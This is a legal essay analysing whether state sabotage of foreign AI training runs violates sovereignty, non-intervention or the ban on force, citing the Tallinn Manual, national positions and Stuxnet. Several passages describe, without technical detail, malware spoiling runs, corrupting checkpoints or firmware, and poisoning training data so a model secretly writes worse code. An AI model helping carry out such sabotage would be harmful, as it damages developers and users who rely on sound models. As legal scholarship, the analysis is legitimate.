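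## Sovereignty: when remote sabotage violates it

If State A's hackers spoil a training run (operation 4), they change what machines in State B produce. State B's obvious complaint is that this violates its territorial sovereignty, its exclusive authority over its own territory. In the *Island of Palmas* case of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber described sovereignty as the right to exercise in a part of the globe, "to the exclusion of any other State, the functions of a State".

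### What the courts have protected

The leading case is *Corfu Channel*, the 1949 judgment on Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice found that British warships had sailed through the strait lawfully before the minesweeping, because the law of the sea gives ships a right of innocent passage, but that no such exception covered the minesweeping itself. The court called respect for territorial sovereignty "an essential foundation of international relations" and declared that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty, although it treated Albania's own failures as extenuating circumstances. Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, point out that Britain claimed an exception to the rule against violating sovereignty and never denied that the rule existed.

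In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court identified a "duty of every State to respect the territorial sovereignty of others", separate from the rules on force and intervention. Spector's *In Defense of Sovereignty, in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* notes that the court applied this duty to unarmed American flights over Nicaragua without relying on any other rule. In 2015 the court held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing soldiers on Costa Rican territory, but it did not decide whether this was also a use of force.

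These cases show that a state can violate another's sovereignty without using force. They are less helpful about operation 4, because each involved ships, aircraft or soldiers physically entering the territory. The *Nuclear Tests* case was closer to a remote operation. Australia complained that fallout from French tests in the Pacific was drifting onto its land, and objected to "the mere fact of trespass" as well as to the harm, but the court dismissed the case without deciding the point. For intangible intrusions, Spector suggests looking to the law on cross-border pollution and radio interference. Pollution law may not help State B much, since it usually deals with appreciable damage.

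### Whether sovereignty is a rule or a principle

Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 reads: "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." Britain denies that any such rule exists. In a 2018 speech, its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international system but was "not persuaded that we can currently extrapolate from that general principle a specific rule". CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, a collection of national positions, reproduces the speech and two later British statements. In the 2021 statement, Britain argues mainly that a prohibition must be clearly established in custom or in a treaty. It considers the general concept of sovereignty too unclear a basis for a prohibition that goes further than the ban on intervention.

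On Britain's view, operation 4 breaks general international law only if it is a use of force or an unlawful intervention, which requires coercion. Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, say that hostile cyber operations seldom reach either threshold. Most would therefore be unfriendly but lawful.

Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, lawyers with senior experience at the US Department of Defense, defended a similar view in 2017. They argued that because states have made very different rules for airspace, coastal waters and outer space, sovereignty has no fixed content that applies automatically to computers. States would therefore have to develop the rules through practice or treaties. Corn and Taylor also worried that a general prohibition would hamper operations against terrorists who use servers in other countries.

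Schmitt and Vihul reply that these differences presuppose a general rule. Ships need a right of passage only because coastal waters are otherwise closed to foreign states, and states needed a treaty to keep sovereignty out of outer space. This is convincing about the sea but less so about space, where the treaty may just have settled an open question. They also cite a 1999 assessment in which the Department of Defense itself said that states might well come to regard an unauthorized electronic intrusion as a violation of sovereignty. Both worked on the Manual, so they are defending their own work. Still, their answer to the worry about terrorists has some force for AI too, because State B can claim any legal freedom that State A claims on foreign computers.

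An article published by the European Society of International Law (ESIL) argues that sovereignty has legal consequences even if it is a principle rather than a rule, so the choice between the two may matter less than both sides assume.

American statements are more ambiguous than Britain's, though commentators often group the two countries together. In 2020 Ney, the Defense Department lawyer, doubted that "all infringements on sovereignty in cyberspace necessarily involve violations of international law", which leaves open the possibility that some do. The United States was more direct in 2021, when it stated that a cyber operation without the territorial state's consent could violate international law "in certain circumstances", even if it falls below the thresholds for force and intervention, but it did not specify those circumstances.

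#### The evidence from practice

Supporters of the rule point to incidents outside cyberspace. After Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, a senior Nazi official, from Buenos Aires in 1960, the UN Security Council treated the matter as a violation of Argentina's sovereignty and called for reparation. Wheatley's *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning* finds only five incidents in Schmitt and Vihul's survey in which one state expressly invoked sovereignty against another, all of them in the physical world.

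The opponents' best evidence is that victims of cyber operations rarely, if ever, complain that a rule of sovereignty was broken. Goldsmith and Loomis, in *Defend Forward and Sovereignty*, call the wording of Rule 4 banal, because everyone agrees that some rules protect sovereignty. They object that the Manual's commentary derives additional prohibitions from sovereignty with little legal authority. According to Wheatley, they found no operation in which the victim complained of a breach of a customary rule of sovereignty. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany also found none in a set of cases that included Shamoon, an operation blamed on Iran that destroyed the hard drives of tens of thousands of computers in Saudi Arabia.

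The victim's failure to mention sovereignty after Shamoon is hard to interpret. Almost no government would accept that another state may destroy its computers at will, so the omission probably reflects how governments complain more than what they consider lawful. Still, supporters of the rule cannot cite a single clear case of a state enforcing it against a cyber operation.

Wheatley concludes that state practice alone cannot prove the rule and instead derives one from the nature of statehood. If only State B may exercise the functions of a state on its territory, other states must not exercise them there. The resulting prohibition is narrower than Rule 4. It covers agents who operate inside State B and remote operations that take over a governmental function, such as policing. Other remote operations are outside its scope, even if they obstruct the government's work, so State A could spoil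 a training run from its own territory without violating State B's sovereignty.

#### Where states stood in 2026

Many governments have gone further than Wheatley's version. Wheatley lists 18 states that accept a rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, including China, France, Germany and Iran. Brazil, Japan, Norway, Poland and Romania take the same view in statements reproduced by CCDCOE. Temple University Law School's *A Victim’s Perspective on International Law in Cyberspace* adds Costa Rica and Ireland, and Slovenia joined them in a 2026 position paper. That makes at least 26 states, not counting the 55 members of the African Union, whose common position also treats sovereignty as a rule.

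A clear majority of the NATO governments that have stated a position treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break, while Britain, with some American support, does not. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* describes a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu that found 17 of the 32 allies had published their own positions by early 2026. Ten more had stated a position only through a European Union declaration of November 2024, and five had published nothing.

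Most of the world's states have not taken an individual position. But the evidence that a rule exists is much stronger than when the Manual appeared in 2017, and Britain now looks isolated in rejecting the rule outright. Governments agree far less about how much harm an operation must do to break it.

### The thresholds in Rule 4

According to the Tallinn experts, an operation can violate a state's sovereignty either by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its "inherently governmental functions".

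To judge whether an operation violates territorial integrity, the experts looked at its effects. They all agreed that a state violates another's sovereignty if it remotely causes physical damage or injury on the other's territory. They also agreed that causing a loss of functionality is a violation if the owner has to repair or replace physical components to get the system working again, because the result resembles physical damage. Schmitt and Vihul give the example of a server park whose systems an attacker permanently compromises from abroad. The park no longer fulfils its intended role, just as if someone had blown it up.

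The experts could not agree on which less severe effects violate sovereignty. Some set the minimum at effects that require physical repair. Others would also have counted effects such as making a program operate differently or altering or deleting stored data. Schmitt and Vihul say that the experts deliberately left the question to states in the Manual.

Interfering with or usurping another state's governmental functions violates its sovereignty even without damage or coercion. State A would interfere with State B's functions by blocking the computers that State B uses to collect taxes or run elections. It would usurp a function if its police remotely searched a computer in State B without consent.

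### What states have adopted

The quotations in this table come from CCDCOE's collection, except Slovenia's, which comes from its own position paper. The last column applies each position to a spoiled training run in a private cluster whose hardware is intact.

| State | What violates sovereignty | Spoiled run |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2021) | No separate rule beyond non-intervention | No violation |
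| Canada (2022) | "significant harmful effects", judged in the same way as for physical activities | Doubtful |
| Czech Republic (2020) | Damage or disruption "with a significant impact on national security, economy, public health or environment" | Only if the harm is national in scale |
| Germany (2021) | Physical harm, and possibly "certain substantial non-physical (i.e. software-related) functional impairments" | Possible |
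| Norway (2021) | Physical damage; lost functionality "may amount to a violation" | Possible |
| Poland (2022) | "serious adverse effects within the territory of a state", physical or not | Probable |
| Sweden (2022) | Damage or lost functionality; "altering and interfering with data" may be enough | Probable |
| Slovenia (2026) | "temporary or permanent loss of functionality", if intended | Probable |
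| France (2019) | "any unauthorised penetration by a State of French systems" | Violation on entry |

Several of these governments endorse the Manual but read it differently. The Netherlands accepts Rule 4 in general but calls its precise interpretation "a matter of debate". Canada uses the Manual's example of physical repair but adds that an operation requiring "rebooting or the reinstallation of an operating system" is probably not a violation. Sweden would treat some changes to data as violations even if they cause no physical harm.

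China may not belong on Terry's list of opponents of a threshold. Its 2021 statement mentions "unauthorized penetration into the network systems" of another state, but the same sentence also mentions disruption, damage and the undermining of sovereign rights. It is unclear whether the penetration has to cause one of these to violate sovereignty.

Most of these states hold that sovereignty protects a cluster even when a company owns it. Norway, Poland, Slovenia and Sweden expressly say that it covers private infrastructure. Schmitt and Vihul thought that the 2014 attack on the computers of Sony Pictures, a film studio, violated American sovereignty if a state was responsible.

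### A spoiled training run

Suppose the company plans a 90-day run. From day 30, State A's malware makes small changes to the calculations, and the model stops improving as it should. The engineers blame ordinary instability until day 80, when they find the malware. They remove it and resume from the version they saved on day 30. They have lost 50 days of computing, or $250 million if a day on the cluster costs $5 million. If the malware had also corrupted every saved version, they would lose all 80 days, or $400 million.

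Nothing in the building is broken, so State B cannot rely on physical damage to show a violation of sovereignty. The size of the financial loss doesn't change this, because the Tallinn experts agreed only on physical effects.

Whether the cluster lost functionality depends on how its function is defined. State A will argue that the chips' function is to calculate, which they did throughout. State B will argue that the company built the cluster to train models and could not do so for 50 days. State B's argument better describes what the company lost, and Schmitt and Vihul's phrase about a server park's "intended role" supports it. But their example involved permanent compromise, whereas this company could restart its training run without replacing anything. The operation therefore falls outside the part of Rule 4 on which all the experts agreed.

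State B has a stronger argument from the national positions. Norway counts malware that encrypts data and makes it unusable "for a substantial period of time" as a possible violation, and such malware also leaves the hardware intact. Corrupted weights are arguably worse than encrypted ones, since no key will restore them. State A could answer that ransomware takes away data the victim already had, while most of the weights State A spoiled would never have existed without further training. That distinction seems weak if State A also corrupted the saved versions, which the company already had.

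State B would have a harder case under Canada's position, which requires a loss of functionality to cause significant harm similar to that caused by physical damage. Having to reinstall software is not enough. State B could argue that a fire that closed the cluster for 50 days would have cost the company the same computing time. Canada also considers disruption of economic activities, which supports State B's case. A court might still hesitate to treat one company's delay as equivalent to a fire.

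Germany would look at all the circumstances. It treats harm to a company "of special public interest" as a sign, though not proof, of a violation, and a leading AI developer could well be such a company. The Czech test is stricter because State B would have to show a significant impact on its economy or national security. Losing $250 million would have little effect on a large economy. State B would have a stronger case on national security if its government depended on the model.

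State A might try to stay below every threshold by causing many small failures, each of which delays the company by a day or two. This might not work. Canada says a series of cyber activities can violate sovereignty through its combined effects, even if no single activity would.

The dispute about thresholds largely stops mattering if State A uses someone inside State B, because both the Tallinn experts and Wheatley would treat that as a violation. If the employee from operation 2 installs the malware on State A's instructions, State B does not have to prove how much harm the malware did. State A therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to work remotely.

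If the case reached a court, the judges would have to decide what customary law requires and could not simply apply each government's preferred test to that government. However, a state that persistently objects while a customary rule is forming may not be bound by it, and Britain objected publicly in 2018, 2021 and 2022. State B would therefore have more trouble with this claim if State A were Britain.

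A state that spoils a long training run from abroad probably violates sovereignty if the rule covers serious but temporary losses of functionality. A growing number of governments say the rule does or may cover such losses, but no court has decided the question and state practice is not settled. According to ComplexDiscovery's account of the NATO survey, most allies would condemn an operation with substantial harmful effects, excuse one with negligible effects, and judge anything in between case by case.

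### If the company has to rebuild

The company might have to wipe thousands of machines and reinstall their software before it could resume the run. Under Canada's approach, this work alone would probably not make the operation unlawful, but under Germany's or Slovenia's, the cluster's downtime could matter a great deal.

The legal position changes if the malware reaches the firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware, and the engineers cannot remove it, because they would then have to replace the affected parts. Having to replace them meets the test on which all the Tallinn experts agreed, even though State A never physically damaged a chip. Canada also gives the need to repair or replace components as an example of a violation when the harmful effect is significant.

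A cautious company might also replace machines it could have cleaned because it no longer trusts them. Schmitt and Vihul ask whether restoring functionality "requires physical repair", so State A would argue that replacing the machines was the company's choice. State B would answer that a developer cannot responsibly train a valuable model on machines that may still contain foreign malware. The positions do not resolve this, and the answer may depend on whether a competent engineer would have considered the machines safe enough to use after cleaning.

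Under this threshold, State A's malware could do hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of harm by ruining the run and then deleting itself, yet not meet the physical test, while malware that ruins a few circuit boards would meet it. Poland's test avoids this awkward result because it depends on how serious the effects are, whether or not they are physical.

### If the laboratory works for the government

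State B could also rely on the protection of governmental functions, but it would not be enough that the army is one of the company's customers. The sabotage must interfere with something the government does, and a training run that produces a general commercial model may have little to do with the army.

State B's claim is stronger if the company is training the model for the defence ministry. Canada lists national defence among the inherently governmental functions and includes the services those functions depend on. Norway would protect "the performance of key national defence activities" and says that a non-governmental body can perform a governmental function when it exercises powers delegated by the state. A company under contract to supply a model may not exercise such powers, but Norway's statement also covers data and services necessary for the function.

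Spoiling the run disrupts a current defence activity if the army already relies on an older model and needs the new one to keep a missile-warning system working. If the ministry only hopes to use the model in two years, State A has delayed a procurement project. The Czech Republic requires a significant disruption to the exercise of the function, and Canada requires significant harmful effects on it. Norway's statement sets no such minimum for damage, but it too leaves the exact threshold to the facts of each case.

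Romania uses broader wording and regards a state's cyber operation as a violation if it interferes "in any way" with another state's exercise of its sovereign prerogatives. Wheatley would reject the claim in all these cases, because State A obstructs State B's defence work but does not take it over. Most published positions, however, treat interference as sufficient.

### A model that is secretly worse

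State A may not want the company to ever discover the sabotage. Instead of ruining the run, it could change part of the training data so that the finished model writes poor code or makes more mistakes on engineering problems. The company would then complete the run on time and sell the model without knowing anything is wrong.

Here the cluster completed its task, so a loss-of-functionality test fits badly. Germany's term "functional impairments" fits better, because a system can be impaired while it still works, but the impairment must be substantial. Sweden's reference to altered data also covers the case, and France would find a violation as soon as State A entered the system. The Tallinn experts who were willing to find a violation without a loss of functionality considered operations that make programs work differently, but they did not agree on whether such operations violate sovereignty.

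State B might find the malware and still have difficulty proving that it made the model substantially worse. The company has no undamaged version to compare with the one it sold, and training one might cost as much as the original run. Even if the company trained one, the two models could differ somewhat without any sabotage.

The most serious effects may appear later. If a power company uses the model to write control software and an error causes a fire, Germany would regard a violation as highly probable, provided the fire can be traced to the cyber operation. If hospitals use the model and have to suspend treatment, Canada could treat this as interference with health care, which it counts as a governmental function. Canada considers unintended consequences as well as intended ones, but Slovenia's general formula requires an intention to cause the harm, so State A might escape responsibility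 under it for a fire it did not intend. If the company sells the model abroad, a third state that suffers serious enough damage would have its own claim against State A.

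## Non-intervention: when pressure on a foreign AI programme is coercion

State B may also claim that State A has intervened in its affairs, which requires neither damage nor entry into its networks. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice set two conditions for a prohibited intervention. It must concern a matter that the target state may "decide freely", such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. It must also use "methods of coercion", which the court called the very essence of the wrong. American support for the contras met both conditions because the United States meant to force Nicaragua's government to change policies it was entitled to choose for itself. The court did not need to decide whether the United States also wanted to overthrow that government. Rule 66 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the same prohibition to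 cyber operations.

### Why states accept this rule more readily than sovereignty

The UN Charter does not spell out a rule of non-intervention between states, but governments have affirmed one many times. The United States voted for a General Assembly declaration on the subject in 1965, while calling it "only a statement of political intention". The Assembly repeated its main points in the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, and the American representative made no such remark. The court relied on this history. In 2021 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that non-intervention applies to what states do with computers, but Wheatley points out that the group did not affirm a rule of sovereignty.

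Governments also give up little by accepting the rule. It prohibits only coercion, so they can still spy on, lobby and criticize one another. Copying model weights, for example, is not coercive. The United States describes non-intervention as a "relatively narrow rule".

The agreement is more limited than it appears, because the court never defined coercion. The Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Britain all acknowledge that its meaning is not fully settled. Britain has a particular reason to want a broad definition. It has rejected a separate rule of sovereignty, so it needs non-intervention to cover hostile operations that fall short of force.

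### Whether AI development is a matter for the state alone

State B is making economic policy when it lets companies train large models and when it decides how to fund, tax and regulate them, so these decisions all fall within the first condition. China's 2021 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, is that states must not intervene in other states' rights to "survival, security and development in cyberspace", which seems broad enough to include an AI programme.

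The protection still applies when the company is privately owned, and Costa Rica expressly extends it to choices carried out by private entities. But the rule protects State B's freedom to choose, not the company's business. If State A sabotages the company only to help a competitor win customers, State B can still set whatever AI policy it likes. Switzerland says that paralyzing a "systemically relevant" company could amount to economic coercion. A developer whose models are used in banks, hospitals and ministries might qualify, but a start-up with one unfinished model almost certainly would not.

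The *Nicaragua* judgment gives State A little support if it replies that a project as dangerous as Hendrycks and colleagues fear is no longer State B's own affair. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively, and the court answered that only rules a state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, limit its armaments. If a state may build up its army even when its neighbors feel threatened, the danger of a training run cannot by itself take away a state's right to decide whether to proceed.

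The International Court of Justice has held that a state's domestic policy is its own to decide, provided that it violates no international obligation. One such obligation may already apply to AI. Under the *Corfu Channel* judgment, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. From this and from cases on cross-border pollution, many lawyers derive a duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm abroad. If a state knows that an AI project on its territory could escape control and injure people in other countries, it may be obliged to require precautions. Pressure to make it do so would then fall outside the non-intervention rule. The state would still be free to choose among adequate precautions, so a demand that it abandon its whole AI programme would usually go too far.

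If State A and State B had agreed by treaty to cap the size of training runs, State B could not claim a free choice to exceed the cap. The court accepted that a state can bind itself even on domestic questions such as elections. But it found that Nicaragua's promise of free elections was only political, and that a binding promise would have been owed to the Organization of American States, not to the United States. A political pledge at a summit to develop AI carefully would therefore not entitle State A to coerce State B, and State A could not enforce a cap that State B had agreed only with a third state.

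Costa Rica seems to disagree that a treaty can take a matter outside the non-intervention rule. It describes the matters as protected "irrespective of a State's new undertakings under international law", which is hard to reconcile with the court's words "decide freely". Even if a treaty can do this, that does not make sabotage lawful. State A could still violate State B's sovereignty by spoiling a run that broke the cap, and would need a separate justification.

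### Two views of coercion

On the narrow view, coercion means forcing a state to change what it does. The Netherlands defines it as compelling a state to take a course "that it would not otherwise voluntarily pursue", and adds that the intervening state must aim to change the target's behavior. Norway, Italy, Austria, Estonia and Switzerland use similar definitions. The Tallinn experts defined coercion as an act designed to deprive a state of its freedom of choice, by which they meant forcing it to act or refrain from acting against its will. Katharina Ziolkowski, whom Wheatley quotes, reports that scholars require massive influence, enough to induce a decision a free state would not have made.

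On the wider view, an act is coercive if it deprives a state of control over the matter. Australia refers to means that "effectively deprive the State of the ability to control, decide upon or govern" sovereign matters. New Zealand, Canada and the Czech Republic also refer to deprivation, although the Czech position still includes an effect on the target's behavior. France's wording may be the broadest, since it covers interference that "causes or may cause harm" to the country's political, economic, social or cultural system.

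Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman, made the fullest case for the wider view in a 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*. She accepted that forcing a state into a specific act is coercion, but argued that a disruptive operation can be coercive even if nobody can identify such an act. She drew on an old formula from *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard British treatise, which treats loss of control as the mark of intervention. Her examples include shutting down hospital computers, cutting off power and disrupting a state's ability to raise taxes. AI development is not among them, though she did not present the list as complete. Lawfare describes the speech as an expanded interpretation of the rule. Among scholarly works, Wheatley's *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle* (2020) goes further and treats disinformation campaigns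 as coercive if they are meant to paralyze policy or manipulate the population's views.

Election hacking is the best argument for the wider view of coercion. Many governments, including Norway and the United States, regard secretly changing another country's election results as a prohibited intervention. Yet the hackers demand nothing from the victim's government, which may never find out if they succeed. Austria requires that the hackers aim to compel a change of policy, but its own example of a violation is a disinformation campaign that causes a government to resign, which also involves no demand.

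Defining coercion as depriving a target of control risks making the rule too broad, because almost any harmful act deprives somebody of control over something. Governments limit the rule in two ways. Germany and New Zealand, like most of the Tallinn experts, require an intention to intervene or to deprive the target of control. New Zealand would sometimes infer that intention from the effects. Germany and Ireland require effects comparable to those of coercion outside cyberspace.

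### Sabotage that looks like a technical fault

Suppose the engineers never find State A's malware and restart the spoiled training run. On the narrow view, State B would probably lose a non-intervention claim, because State A demanded nothing, State B's government changed no policy, and State A's aim was to delay a model. The underlying difficulty, according to Wheatley, is that lawyers often think of coercion as making the victim consciously do something unwillingly, while the victim of a secret hack is often unaware of it.

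Most of the Tallinn experts thought the victim need not know. This helps State B only a little, because State A must still be trying to change what State B does. State B would have a better argument if State A wanted the repeated failures to persuade State B's ministers that large models were a waste of money. Even then, State A would be changing the policy by deception rather than pressure, and it is doubtful that the narrow view covers deception.

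On the wider view, State B's ignorance does not matter, but State B has to show that it lost control of a matter it was entitled to decide. One spoiled training run in a private cluster is weak evidence of that, because the government can still fund and regulate AI as it pleases and the company can try again. State B would have a strong case if State A ruined every large run in the country for three years, because State A would in effect be deciding whether State B had advanced AI. A single run might be enough if the defense ministry depended on it, because New Zealand lists national security among the protected functions, but it also requires significant effects.

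### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow China's progress in advanced computing. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend chip controls, mainly to keep terrorists and small hostile states from getting them. Such controls may set back a foreign laboratory more than malware would, but they are much easier to defend legally.

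A ban on selling one kind of product to another state is unlikely to be intervention, mainly because of the *Nicaragua* judgment. The United States had ended economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua conceded that some of these measures were lawful individually but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The court was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach, and gave no reasons. A ban on one kind of product is a narrower measure than that embargo, which covered all trade with a small, dependent economy.

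Under the narrow view, much depends on whether State A attaches a demand. If it only wants State B's laboratories to have fewer chips, it seeks no decision from State B. If it offers to resume sales once State B closes its largest AI project, it is seeking a policy change, and its defense rests on the *Nicaragua* holding and the long practice of Western governments. That defense may be weakening. The Friendly Relations Declaration already mentioned economic measures as a means of coercion, and Costa Rica includes "significant political or economic pressure" among such means. In 2023 the European Union, whose members had usually resisted claims that economic pressure can be coercive, adopted a regulation that lets it respond when foreign states use trade measures to force changes in its policies.

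The wider view is awkward for the governments that hold it. If State A designs export controls to leave State B unable to build what it has decided to build, that sounds very much like depriving State B of control. Yet Britain and Australia restrict strategic exports themselves and are unlikely to call the practice unlawful. They can argue that State A is withholding its own goods, and that State B's freedom to set its AI policy does not include a right to buy State A's chips unless a trade agreement provides one. A saboteur, by contrast, interferes with chips that State B's company already has.

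### An announced threat

Suppose State A announces that it will sabotage any foreign training run above a certain size, and State B is planning one. This threat fits the narrow view of coercion almost exactly, because State A has set a limit and a penalty to make State B give up a run that State B is free to permit. Strategists distinguish deterring a state from acting and compelling it to act, but the legal definitions cover both because they include forcing a state to refrain. Supporters of the wider view would also consider the threat coercive, since they accept everything the narrow definition covers and add loss of control.

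If State A threatens to corrupt State B's training data but never does so, non-intervention is probably the only general rule State B can invoke. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits threats of force, but no general rule prohibits threats to commit lesser wrongs, such as violating another state's sovereignty. The African Union and Costa Rica both hold that threats of intervention can breach the rule of non-intervention, and New Zealand mentions "dictatorial threats". Most published positions do not discuss threats short of force in detail, so the point is not settled.

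State B could complain even if it ignored the threat and finished the run. The African Union says an unsuccessful attempt at intervention is still unlawful. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, argued in 2023 that requiring success would put states with better defenses at a disadvantage. That seems right, because otherwise the legality of a threat would depend on how well its target could resist it.

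The threatened harm must still be serious. Germany requires conduct that "manifestly" bends the victim's will. A threat to delay a training run by an hour would not meet that standard, but a threat to ruin months of work probably would. Even if State A shared Britain's view of sovereignty, sabotage to enforce a limit on State B's AI policy would itself be coercive. State A therefore could not simply assume that remote sabotage breaks no rule and argue that it may threaten what it may lawfully do.

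The coercion requirement creates a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Deterrence works best when rivals know which projects will provoke sabotage and believe the threat, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "clearly communicated escalation ladders". But communicating them would give State B evidence of a demand, a threat and an intention to coerce. State A could therefore breach the non-intervention rule by publishing a policy it never has to carry out, yet avoid breaching it by secretly ruining a training run. The secret operation might still violate sovereignty, which the announcement alone would not. If State A instead kept its limits secret, State B would struggle to prove a demand, but might also cross a limit by mistake.

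The two governments could avoid the problem with a treaty that allowed each to disable the other's training runs above a fixed size. An operation within the treaty's terms would not be coercive, because both states had consented to it. The United States accepts that the non-intervention rule does not prohibit acts to which a state voluntarily consents. State A might obtain such a treaty by threatening sabotage. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state procured it by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter, but the article does not mention lesser pressure. State B might therefore be bound by a treaty it signed for fear of malware, unless the threatened operation would have amounted to force.

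## Use of force and armed attack: when sabotage crosses the threshold

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force against any state's territory or political independence, and any other force that conflicts with the UN's purposes. A missile strike on the cluster in State B plainly falls under this ban. Malware is harder to classify, because the states that drafted the Charter in 1945 were thinking of armies and bombs and never defined "force".

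If State A's operation against State B is a use of force, State A needs one of the few grounds on which international law allows force. If it is also an armed attack, Article 51 of the UN Charter lets State B respond with force in self-defence, including with conventional weapons, even if State A used only malware.

### What counts as force

The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the UN Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. Rule 68 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accordingly applies Article 2(4) to cyber operations. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, surveyed government statements on the subject and found no government that disagrees.

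Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that qualifies as one. Scale means the amount of harm, and effects means the kind of harm. The Tallinn experts took the phrase from the *Nicaragua* judgment, where the court used it to identify armed attacks. They reasoned that the test could also identify uses of force, because every armed attack is a use of force. Many governments have since adopted the test, and NATO has adopted it in its cyber doctrine.

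The test works best when an operation kills people or causes physical damage. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a collection of national positions, includes an American list of clear cases: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. Israel's example is hacking a railway so that trains collide. The test is harder to apply to sabotage of an AI cluster because the cluster's failure may injure nobody.

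For operations that neither injure nor destroy, the experts listed factors that governments would probably consider:

- severity: how much harm the operation does, and how far it affects critical national interests
- immediacy: how soon the harm appears
- directness: how closely the harm follows from the operation, without other causes in between
- invasiveness: how far the operation intrudes into systems that the victim meant to keep secure
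- measurability: how easily the victim can quantify the harm
- military character: whether the operation has a connection with military operations
- state involvement: how closely a state is tied to it
- presumptive legality: whether it resembles conduct that international law generally permits, such as economic pressure

Severity is the only factor that can settle the question by itself. The experts meant the eight factors as a prediction of how governments would react, not as legal criteria, and governments choose freely among them. Denmark finds all eight useful, the African Union looks at the attack's duration and the location of the targets, and the United States includes the attacker's intent. Two governments could therefore apply "scale and effects" to the same operation and reach different conclusions.

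On these factors, spoiling a training run is probably not a use of force. It is invasive, a state is behind it, and the company can measure the lost computing time, but it breaks nothing and the harm builds up over weeks. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen reach a similar conclusion about poisoning the data that Chinese developers use to train their models. They also argue that carefully designed sabotage of this kind might break no rule of international law. That holds only if sovereignty is not a rule that sabotage can violate. Corn has argued elsewhere that it is not, but most governments with a published position disagree.

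### What makes force an armed attack

In *Nicaragua*, the court distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave ones. Rule 71 of the Manual follows the court, again using scale and effects but with a higher threshold. State B can therefore suffer unlawful force without being allowed to use force in reply.

The United States does not recognize this gap. In its view, any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defence, although the response must still be necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position an outlier, since no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations. It gives the United States more room to respond when it is sabotaged, but the same reading of the Charter could entitle China to respond with force if American malware burned out a few racks of chips there.

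State A cannot avoid the armed-attack threshold just by splitting its sabotage into small operations. The Tallinn experts would add up related operations by the same attacker, or by attackers acting together, and France and Singapore agree. NATO has also said that cyber activities could cumulatively amount to an armed attack.

### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for operation 5, malware that destroys equipment, is Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010. It infected the controllers at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges that enrich uranium until many broke, while the operators saw normal readings. Outside estimates put the loss at about 1,000 centrifuges, and MIRI puts it at 11 percent of those the malware could have affected. Many researchers and journalists attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

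The first Tallinn Manual treated Stuxnet as a clear use of force, but its experts disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage was serious enough, but accepted that whoever was responsible might have had a claim of self-defence against a future Iranian attack.

Iran did not itself claim that Stuxnet was a use of force, although the experts did. In November 2010 its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, played down the damage, saying that Iran's enemies had used software to cause problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute in 2024, reported that no state had asserted that Stuxnet was a use of force. In 2021 Brazil observed more broadly that no state was known to have claimed that any cyberattack violated the prohibition on the use of force.

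Because of this silence, the best-known case rests on expert opinion rather than any state's legal claim. The silence does not show that governments consider such sabotage lawful, since a government that says it suffered an armed attack may come under pressure to retaliate. Iran's armed forces published a position in 2020 that covers "material damage to property and/or persons" when it is widespread and grave. Even under that position, Stuxnet's status is open to doubt, because the loss of 1,000 centrifuges at one plant was arguably grave but not obviously widespread.

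### Malware that destroys the cluster's equipment

Suppose State A's malware takes over the cluster's cooling and power controls and burns out 5,000 chips worth $30,000 each. The hardware loss is $150 million, well below the $250 million that the spoiled training run cost the company. Yet burning out the chips is almost certainly a use of force, because it physically destroys them, as a bomb could.

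The fact that most of the cluster survived would not help State A. Stuxnet left almost nine-tenths of the centrifuges within its reach intact, and the experts still called it a use of force. MIRI expects malware to have similar trouble destroying AI hardware completely, since the machines may differ from site to site and operators can cut the power.

Sabotage may have to cause a minimum level of damage to count as a use of force. Some scholars hold that Article 2(4) prohibits force on any scale. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, replies that this would trivialize a rule whose breach has very serious consequences, and argues that the harm must be sufficiently serious. On that view, ruining 5,000 chips would probably be a use of force, but scorching three circuit boards probably would not.

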